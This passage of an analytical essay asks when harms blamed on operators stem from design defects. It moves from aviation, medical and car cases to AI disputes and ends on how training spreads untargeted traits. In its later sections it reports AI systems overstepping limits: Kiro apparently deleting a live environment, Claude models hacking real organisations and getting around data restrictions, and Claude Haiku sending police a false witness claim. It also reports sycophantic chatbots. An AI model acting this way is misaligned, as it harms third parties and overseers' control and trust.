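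The NTSB wanted 737 recorders to measure both how hard pilots pushed the controls and how the rudder moved, because comparing the two would distinguish a pilot's mistake from a fault. In February 1995 it urged the FAA to have every 737 record control inputs and rudder position by the end of that year. The FAA called the schedule "extremely aggressive" and missed it. The Eastwind incident happened less than six months after the proposed deadline, and the plane's recorder did not store the rudder's position. The FAA's eventual rule gave airlines until August 2002 and did not require existing aircraft to record the force on the pedals.

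Makers sometimes refuse to provide records. Therac-25 users asked AECL for a printed log of what the machine had done, to help them diagnose faults. The company said the computer didn't have enough memory, and also refused to show them the source code.

### Lawsuits and sealed settlements

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents and make its engineers testify under oath. But it requires a lawyer who can afford experts and an injured person who suspects the product, which Anderson did not.

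Most lawsuits end in a settlement, often with a promise of secrecy. The injured person may need the money and has little reason to refuse, while the company avoids publicity and further claims. A court order may keep the documents confidential, so the next victim's lawyer has to start again. A few states, including Florida, restrict agreements that conceal a public hazard. But a settlement can slow recognition of a defect even after a lawyer has found it. General Motors, for example, settled with Brooke Melton's family several months before it recalled the defective cars.

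### Insiders and journalists

Insiders often know about a defect first, but they need somebody in authority to act. Bert Dunn at Babcock & Wilcox gave his warning 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, and V. P. Volkov explained the Chernobyl accident within five days. Both wrote to colleagues or superiors who had the power to act and didn't. Going public might have been more effective, but they could have lost their jobs, and Volkov, in the Soviet Union, could have faced worse.

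Journalists can make a warning harder to ignore. Acohido spent two years on the rudder series for The Seattle Times, using federal records, Boeing documents and legal briefs from accident cases. The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Seattle Times, by Byron Acohido* says the series contributed to new FAA requirements. The newspaper was also the first to reveal that Boeing had misinformed the FAA about the MAX's flight controls, according to The Daily Herald's *Seattle Times wins Pulitzer Prize for Boeing 737 Max coverage*. But journalists can also mislead, as *60 Minutes* did when it showed a rigged Audi.

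### Investigators and second disasters

Independent investigators need legal powers, time and technical help that doesn't come only from the maker. The NTSB depended on Boeing for much of its rudder data and testing, so it brought in a panel of outside experts, who helped identify the jam. The NTSB can only recommend changes and must persuade the FAA to impose them. The Seattle Times reported that Boeing's resistance delayed the NTSB's rudder recommendations by 19 months.

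A second disaster can persuade people that a design is defective when other evidence has failed to, but by then more people have died. After one crash, a maker can plausibly blame an unusually poor crew. That became much harder when a second 737 MAX crashed with different pilots from a different airline. But a second disaster may not reveal the cause if it leaves as little evidence as the first. Pittsburgh was the second rudder crash, and Boeing admitted there was a problem only two years later, after a later crew had survived to describe what happened.

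## How often is operator blame correct?

The table of delays includes only cases in which somebody eventually acknowledged a design defect, so its seven cases can't show how often it is wrong to blame the operator. Suppose investigators blame operators for 1,000 accidents. Whether they are wrong 50 times or 500 times, historians will mostly write about the cases in which they were wrong, because a pilot's bad mistake is less interesting to write about. This is *selection bias*, a distortion caused by how cases are chosen.

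Selection also leaves out some wrongly blamed operators. If nobody finds the defect, the accident stays on file as the operator's fault, as Candice Anderson's did for ten years. The number of known reversals is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number of wrongly blamed operators is.

### Looking for a denominator

There seems to be no good overall estimate of how often investigators are wrong to blame operators. To calculate one, we would need a count of the accidents they attributed to operators and a reliable second opinion on each. The obvious sources for an estimate all have problems.

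Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected vehicle defect. But the agency may deny a petition partly because its resources are limited, so a denial doesn't prove that the drivers were at fault. Decisions not to investigate, or to close an investigation without finding a defect, are no more reliable as evidence of driver error. In 2007 NHTSA staff proposed investigating why airbags in Chevrolet Cobalts were failing to inflate, but the agency decided against it. A count of outcomes that year would have included the Cobalt among the cars with no known defect.

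Reinvestigations are more thorough than the original investigations, but people usually reopen a case because they have found evidence against the original explanation. The share of reopened cases that end in a reversal is therefore likely to be much higher than the share of all original explanations that are wrong.

General Motors' compensation fund for the ignition switch does provide a denominator, the total number of claims. The fund accepted only about 9 per cent of them, even with its lenient standard of proof. Most people who blamed the switch therefore failed to show that it had probably harmed them, just as most Audi drivers who blamed their cars had pressed the wrong pedal. But the claimants came forward after a famous recall, when money was on offer, so we can infer little from their success rate about drivers who blamed themselves and never thought of the switch.

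To get a good estimate, researchers would have to take a random sample of accidents blamed on operators and investigate each one as thoroughly as the Pittsburgh rudder crash, which took four and a half years to investigate.

### Do drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes?

The often-repeated claim that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes comes from a survey with a representative sample. Between July 2005 and December 2007, researchers working for NHTSA went to the scenes of 5,470 American crashes. According to NHTSA, each crash involved at least one light passenger vehicle damaged enough to need towing. Statisticians weighted the sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide.

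NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) normally assigns each crash one "critical reason". This is the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, and is often the last failure in a chain of them. The critical reason was assigned to drivers in 94 per cent of crashes, to vehicles in 2 per cent and to the surroundings in 2 per cent. In the rest, the reason could not be determined. The agency wrote that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as a judgement about fault.

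Choosing the last failure makes a high figure for drivers almost inevitable. A badly designed bend may have been there for years before a driver takes it too fast, so the driver's mistake comes last. The researchers named road design as the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the estimated 2.2 million crashes. The same method would have assigned nearly every wartime wheels-up landing to the pilot or copilot, although changing the shape of a knob could have prevented many of them.

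The researchers were also unlikely to find hidden defects, because they relied mainly on what they could see from outside the vehicles and did not inspect them in detail. Tyres and brakes accounted for more than half of the vehicle problems they identified, while the steering, suspension, transmission and engine together accounted for 3 per cent. NHTSA warned that these figures might not represent internal faults. Cobalts with the weak ignition switch were already on the road, and a researcher investigating a crash involving one could easily have concluded that the driver had not been paying attention.

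People who quote the 94 per cent figure often leave out these warnings. One man submitted the agency's summary to the Maine legislature with testimony that drivers caused 94 per cent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 per cent. He also argued that no data showed vehicle inspections made roads safer. But the survey did not include detailed inspections, so it is poor evidence about what inspections might find.

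The US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, helped to spread the misunderstanding. Its 2016 policy on automated vehicles tied 94 per cent of crashes to human choices or errors, which made it easy to assume that automation could prevent nearly all of them. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, the chair of the NTSB, called on the department to stop using the figure, arguing that it was misleading and relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility for safety. Blaming drivers for 94 per cent of crashes was also hard to reconcile with the "safe system" approach that the department was by then adopting, which treats human mistakes as inevitable and tries to design roads and vehicles so that the mistakes don't kill people.

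The survey is still good evidence that drivers' mistakes immediately precede most crashes. Of the reasons assigned to drivers, 41 per cent were failures to notice something, often through distraction, and 33 per cent were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. These figures would be useful to an engineer designing an automatic brake. But the survey can't show what share of crashes a better car or road would have prevented, and it did not cover what injured people once a crash had begun.

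### Two counterfactual questions

It is more useful to ask whether another competent operator would have done the same thing in the same circumstances, and whether a feasible design would have prevented the harm. These examples show that answering one question doesn't settle the other.

| | A feasible design would have prevented the harm | No feasible design would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
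| Other competent operators would have done the same | A wartime copilot confuses two identical levers | A boulder falls onto the road just in front of a careful driver |
| Most competent operators would have acted differently | A nurse ignores several warnings after a drug cabinet offers the wrong drug | A hang-glider pilot takes off in a gale |

The answer to both questions is yes for the copilot, so replacing him would probably not have helped for long. The case of RaDonda Vaught, the nurse in the table, is a good reason to keep the questions separate. A better search screen could have saved her patient, but most nurses would probably have noticed the other warnings.

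When a mistake is rare, investigators can easily misjudge whether competent operators would make it too. Suppose nurses program a certain pump a million times a year and misplace a decimal point once in every 10,000 attempts, or 100 times a year. After each mistake, an investigator could truthfully say that nurses get it right 9,999 times out of 10,000, which makes this nurse look unusually careless. But if the hospitals replaced the nurses who made the mistakes with equally competent ones, they could still expect about 100 mistakes the next year. Investigators should therefore ask how often competent people make the mistake over many attempts, and whether a different design changes that rate, as the Toronto researchers did with pain pumps.

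Hindsight can also distort judgments about design. To judge a design fairly, we should consider only what its maker could have known and built at the time, at a reasonable cost and without creating a worse danger. Many American courts similarly require an injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

Crash researchers can collect evidence on both the operator and the design. In a later study of fatal crashes involving medium-sized trucks, NHTSA planned to record the critical reasons for the crashes and assess whether crash-avoidance technology could have made a difference. It could then record a driver's inattention as the critical reason for a crash and also find that automatic braking would have prevented it.

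### How much should similar reports change our minds?

Investigators usually have to decide whether to look for a defect before they can answer either question. Similar reports from unconnected operators are one reason to look. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much such reports should raise the probability of a defect. The numbers here are illustrative.

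Suppose that 20 per cent of harms blamed on operators hide a design defect. Suppose also that similar reports from unconnected operators turn up in 60 per cent of those cases, but in only 10 per cent of the cases without a defect. Out of 1,000 harms, 200 would hide a defect, and 120 of those would have similar reports. The other 800 would not hide a defect, but 80 of them would have similar reports anyway. The probability of a defect when there are similar reports is therefore

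120 ÷ (120 + 80) = 60 per cent.

If no similar reports turn up, the probability falls to 80 ÷ (80 + 720), or 10 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody has measured.

| Assumed share of harms that hide a defect | Probability with similar reports | Probability without similar reports |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 24% | 2% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% |

Even if the initial probability of a defect is 5 per cent, similar reports raise it to nearly one in four. That would usually justify taking the product apart, particularly if another failure could kill someone, but it isn't enough to declare the product defective.

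The reports also have to be independent. After a television programme blames a car, drivers who pressed the wrong pedal may start to describe their accidents in the same way. If publicity increased the share of cases without a defect that had similar reports from 10 per cent to 30 per cent, finding such reports would raise the probability of a defect from 20 per cent to only 33 per cent.

A lack of reports is much weaker evidence of safety when most problems go unreported, as they did in American hospitals in the 1980s. Suppose only a fifth as many cases had similar reports on file, so that the 60 and 10 per cent became 12 and 2 per cent. Finding such reports would still raise the probability of a defect from 20 to 60 per cent, but finding none would lower it only to about 18 per cent. AECL told the Yakima clinic that there had apparently been no similar injuries. Even if that had been true,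 it would have been weak evidence that the Therac-25 was safe.

### Air India 171

The crash of Air India Flight 171 shows how hard it can be to apply these ideas before an investigation is complete. On 12 June 2025 the Boeing 787 took off from Ahmedabad for London and crashed into a medical college about half a minute later. One passenger survived, but the crash killed 260 people, including 19 on the ground.

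Most of the public evidence comes from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025). About three seconds after take-off, the two engines' fuel switches went from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, and the engines began to lose power. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he didn't. The Indian investigators did not identify which pilot asked the question. The switches returned to "run" about ten and fourteen seconds after the cutoff. Both engines relit, but too late to save the aircraft.

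The fuel switches have a locking feature, so a pilot must lift each one before moving it. In 2018 the FAA warned that some Boeing 737s had switches installed with this feature disengaged. The 787 has similar switches. The FAA recommended inspections but did not consider the problem unsafe enough to require them, and Air India told investigators that it had not carried them out because they were voluntary. Nobody had reported a defect in the crashed aircraft's switches since 2023.

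This evidence leaves open whether a pilot moved the switches deliberately or by mistake, or whether a technical fault was responsible. Reuters reported in 2025 that US officials' early assessment was that the cockpit recording supported the view that the captain had cut off the fuel. The Indian bureau replied that it was too early for definite conclusions, and the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) told parliament that the preliminary report "does not contain any conclusion".

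If a pilot cut off the fuel deliberately, the history of honest mistakes in badly designed cockpits would have little bearing on his responsibility. One could still ask whether the switches should be able to cut off fuel so soon after take-off, but pilots need to shut it off quickly if an engine catches fire. If a pilot moved the switches by mistake, investigators would need to explain how he made that mistake twice in a second despite the locks. A technical explanation would have to account for both switches changing almost together and then changing back.

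On 2 February 2026 another Air India pilot reported a fuel-switch defect after flying a different 787 from London to Bengaluru. This is weaker evidence than the similar report in the Bayesian example, because it came from the same airline after months of publicity about the switches, which may have prompted it. Publicity can't explain the FAA's warning, which came before the crash, but that warning concerned disengaged locks rather than engines losing fuel in flight.

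Later reports disagreed about which aircraft the finding concerned. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) reported that investigators had found no defect in the locking mechanism on the crashed aircraft. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) quoted a minister's written reply about a test in Seattle that Indian regulators had ordered after the February flight. Hindustan Times' *No abnormality found in fuel control switch of Boeing 787 fleet* (2026) also linked the finding to that flight. The test found nothing abnormal in the switch, but this can't rule out a fault in another aircraft's switch. Inspection of the larger unit that contains the tested switch was still under way.

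The dispute over blame may have made the investigation harder. In a July 2026 court filing, the bureau said that speculation and stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses unresponsive, according to The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). Investigators had also conducted a "psychological autopsy", a study of a dead person's state of mind, but the filing did not identify the person or give findings.

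The captain's father has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation. Mehta's *Air India AI 171 Crash* reports that a lawyer on his side objected that three of the five investigators came from the aviation regulator. In July 2026 the court decided to wait for the final report before considering a separate inquiry. In September the Foundation for Aviation Safety accused the bureau of a lack of transparency, according to The New Indian Express's *International aviation watchdog highly critical of AAIB* (2026).

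The government had told the court that the report might appear by mid-September, or by the end of October at the latest. On 18 November 2026, it said the investigation was in its final stage and asked for two to three more weeks, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The bureau had still not published a finding on why the engines lost their fuel.

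## Are harms from AI systems being blamed on users?

Companies have blamed users for several harms involving AI systems. In most of these disputes, as in the Air India case, the two sides are still arguing and nobody has published findings. Crashes of partly automated cars are the main exception, because investigators, prosecutors and juries have finished their work on some of them.

### The safety driver in Tempe

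On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB found from the car's logs that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of where she had been each time the classification changed, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking into the car's path. When it predicted a collision, with 1.2 seconds left, it waited another second before slowing down, because Uber had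 added a delay to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. A few months earlier, it had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one.

In November 2019 the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for doing too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works.

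Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. A county attorney decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation.

Vasquez had more control than the term "moral crumple zone", which is often applied to her, suggests. Devitt (2022), writing about military AI, says operators deserve blame only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are free to choose, though ignorance is no excuse if they caused it themselves. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and she didn't see Herzberg because she was looking at a phone. Punishing only her is harder to defend, since Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happened.

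### Two-thirds of the blame

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

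Tesla blamed McGee, pointing out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies total losses of about $130 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

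The driver still got two-thirds of the blame. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, people also blamed the human more when a human and a machine both made mistakes. But one verdict can't confirm that result, and a driver who looks for his phone at 62 miles per hour deserves a large share of the blame by any standard.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to throw it out, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had ignored a limit in Florida law, neither of which concerns whether Autopilot contributed to the crash.

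Few of these cases reach a jury. A Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine in California in February 2023, killing its driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge let the family argue that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, but the company settled confidentially before trial, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). As a result, the case produced no public finding about the design.

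In other crashes, the evidence points to the driver. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot. This is good evidence that Autopilot did not drive into the house by itself. It does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal, a question that also arose with the Audis.

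### "User error" at Amazon

In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption in Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's anonymous sources said Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", meaning the software and settings the service ran on.

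Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error" and "not AI". Somebody had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that determines what a person or program may change. Amazon added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand.

Amazon's account and the Financial Times' could both be true, because Amazon's explains why so much damage was possible and the Financial Times' explains why Kiro did that particular damage. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. If Kiro did delete a system, the misconfigured role is only half of the explanation, because it explains how Kiro was able to delete the system but not why it did.

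Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have typed the same command. But unlike an ordinary tool, an agent may delete an environment without being told to, as a way of doing something else. If Kiro does this more often than competent engineers would when given the same task, it is part of the problem, even if somebody set the permissions carelessly.

Knowing what the engineer asked Kiro to do, and what, if anything, Kiro asked the engineer to approve, would also help to settle the matter. According to Amazon, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action unless the user changes that setting. An engineer may have approved the deletion, or somebody may have changed the setting so that Kiro did not ask. If the engineer approved a clear request to delete a working system, "user error" is a fair description. It would be less fair if Kiro asked for approval so often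 that engineers had stopped reading its requests, as the Therac-25's operators had learned to press "P". Amazon has not published enough detail to show which of these happened.

Some evidence suggests that programmers check AI's work less carefully than they think they should. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96 per cent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project. The company behind the survey sells a tool for checking code, so it has an interest in the result. Even so, the maker of a coding agent can easily foresee that some users will accept its work without checking it.

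Amazon responded by requiring a second engineer to review access to live systems. This is sensible whichever account is correct, because it guards against bad decisions by both people and software. An outside engineer quoted by TechTarget thought the real surprise was how much access Amazon's staff had.

The interruption was small, affecting one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving AI tools, but Amazon called the claim about a second one "entirely false". The dispute is revealing mainly because Amazon both made the tool and employed the people using it. Amazon was still responsible for the interruption after blaming its own staff, but blaming them protected the reputation of a product it sells.

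### OpenAI's misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and helped him plan his death. They called this "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

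In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI then argued that if anything about his use of ChatGPT had contributed, it was his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company relied on its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

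Defence lawyers routinely list every argument they might need later, so OpenAI's second argument may not be its considered view. It is still the weaker of the two, because even if a court accepts that Adam misused ChatGPT, the misuse was foreseeable. OpenAI had built safeguards against it. It had trained ChatGPT to direct people in distress to a crisis line, and according to the complaint, its monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide.

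According to Daily Journal, OpenAI had also acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that those safeguards can "degrade" during long exchanges, so that ChatGPT might mention a suicide hotline at first but eventually give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This was a general statement made after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove that the safeguards failed him or that OpenAI knew about the problem in time. But it does describe a hazard in the product that a user is in no position to notice.

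The argument about causation is harder to dismiss. Nobody can observe what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, and his earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to that question. Counting messages won't answer it either. The complaint says ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, but that total could include replies telling him to get help as well as dangerous ones. Both sides do at least have the messages between Adam and the chatbot as evidence.

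The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). His claim and the rest of the complaint remain allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT's design contributed to the death or whether Adam misused it. OpenAI has since added parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers who may be in distress. These changes suggest that a safer design was feasible, though they don't amount to an admission.

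### What could OpenAI have known?

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, filed one of the resulting lawsuits against OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had helped the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, plan the attack. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

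OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company also invokes the constitutional protection of free speech, which Joshi says does not cover its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

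The history of operators' honest mistakes therefore does little to help Joshi. But a chatbot differs from most products that criminals use, because its maker receives every message. Another federal complaint, the *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026), alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT what would happen if there were a mass shooting at that university, and that ChatGPT identified his weapons and told him when the student union was busy. If that is true, the warning signs were on OpenAI's computers, though perhaps no employee saw them. Whether the company could have known about them depends partly on what it designed its monitoring to detect.

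False alarms are a good reason not to expect an AI company to warn the police every time its monitor flags a user. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else would report 45 planners and about 50,000 innocent people. Fewer than one report in a thousand would be right. These numbers are invented, but any search for very rare offenders has the same problem. False alarms are a much weaker reason for the chatbot to answer a planner's questions, because a mistaken refusal does an innocent user very little harm.

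OpenAI had faced more than 20 lawsuits over alleged harms from ChatGPT by June 2026, including some over a school shooting that February in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the Tumbler Ridge community, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Adam Raine's parents received a different response, although an apology is not an admission that the product was defective.

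### The states' complaints

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Several of their other allegations concern design. They say that OpenAI's models flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep people talking, that some safeguards are easy to get around, and that its AI agents have broken into other companies' computers. The states call these harms foreseeable (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). California brought its own suit in November, alleging deceptive safety claims and calling the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

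These suits make it harder for OpenAI to blame users. A company that exaggerated the safety of its product can't defend the exaggeration by showing that some customers broke the rules. But a state could win by proving the exaggeration without proving that the design was defective, since a company can oversell even a fairly safe product.

OpenAI's own statements give some support to one of the design allegations. In August 2025 the company said that GPT-5 was less *sycophantic*, or prone to telling people what they want to hear, than the earlier GPT-4o. It also said that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and gave at least 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies. These traits therefore vary between models, and the maker can reduce them. OpenAI's figures don't support the allegation that the company made its models flattering on purpose.

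OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and the incidents in the October suits may all have happened before that. The watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of the new protections don't work as intended. All the states' claims are still allegations.

Legislators may act before the courts decide whether makers or users are liable. A bipartisan group of senators wants both the makers and the users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

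### Companies that blamed the software

Some companies have blamed the AI system instead. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada did not allow this and refused him the money. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

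Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. If the tribunal had blamed either the chatbot or the customer, the airline would not have had to pay.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first blamed a mistake by people and later blamed its models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software set up around the model).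 In effect, it attributed them to operator error, with itself and its contractor as the operators.

Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that judgement, having found a fourth incident, from January, and tested how the models behaved when it changed the evidence in front of them. It now attributed the break-ins partly to misalignment, because the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that their targets were real. This recognition came about eight months after the January incident. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The open connection was still a mistake, and Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened without it.

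In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases and again attributed them to Claude. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

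These reports are evidence that AI companies don't always blame the user. They are weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat a customer, because the incidents happened in its own tests and internal work, where there was no customer to blame. But Amazon was also both maker and user in the Kiro dispute, yet it insisted that the cause was "not AI".

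## Does the precedent hold for AI systems that pursue objectives?

Anthropic first blamed a faulty set-up for its models' break-ins, then accepted that the models had also been reckless. This change of mind invites comparison with the older cases, in which makers and authorities blamed operators for accidents that a design defect had helped to cause. Companies now blame users for some harms involving AI, so a design defect may have helped to cause some of those harms too, and that defect may be an objective the developers never intended. Each step in this argument adds an assumption, so the conclusion is less certain than the history it starts from.

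### From old accidents to new ones

The history is sound, but we can't tell from it how often blaming the operator is a mistake. Some AI companies do blame users, as Amazon did over Kiro.

Whether the precedent applies to AI depends on why people blame operators. Hindsight, the cost of a redesign and the rules on shared fault lead people to do so in much the same way whether the product is a car or a chatbot. This similarity is a good reason to look for a defect when a company blames a user, but it isn't evidence of a defect in any particular case.

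The weakest step in the argument is from "a defect" to "a faulty objective", because AI systems can be defective in many other ways. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers had to stay engaged. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts that the NTSB acknowledged errors by both drivers. But the NTSB also found that the car's automated system couldn't identify a crossing lorry and let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Those are weaknesses in the design, but nothing suggests that the car was pursuing the wrong goal.

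Suppose a fifth of the AI harms blamed on users involve an overlooked design defect, and a quarter of those defects are in the system's objective. Then only one in twenty of the harms blamed on users involves a faulty objective. Nobody has measured either fraction, but the share involving a faulty objective can't be larger than the share involving any design defect.

### How training can spread a trait that nobody rewarded

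Developers shape a language model's objectives partly through reinforcement learning, rather than by typing them in. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Training also reinforces anything else that those attempts tend to have in common.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait from one generation to the next. For a trait that one can recognise from the model's answers alone, the equation is

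Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*).

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, *T* is the average of *s* over all the model's answers, and *w* is the factor by which a round of training changes an answer's probability. The covariance is positive if training favours answers that happen to show the trait.

For example, suppose that half of a model's answers flatter the user, and that 60 per cent of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The grader checks only for correctness, not flattery. A round of training multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.8. On average, flattering answers become 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04 times as likely, so their share rises from 50 to 52 per cent.

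Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that solved arithmetic problems. Each problem came with a hint from the user, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right while rewarding only correct answers. They then measured how far a wrong hint pulled the model towards the wrong answer, and the equation's estimates closely matched the results. This is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but a trait is not necessarily an objective, because a model may agree with hints out of something like habit, without its behaviour working towards anybody's approval.

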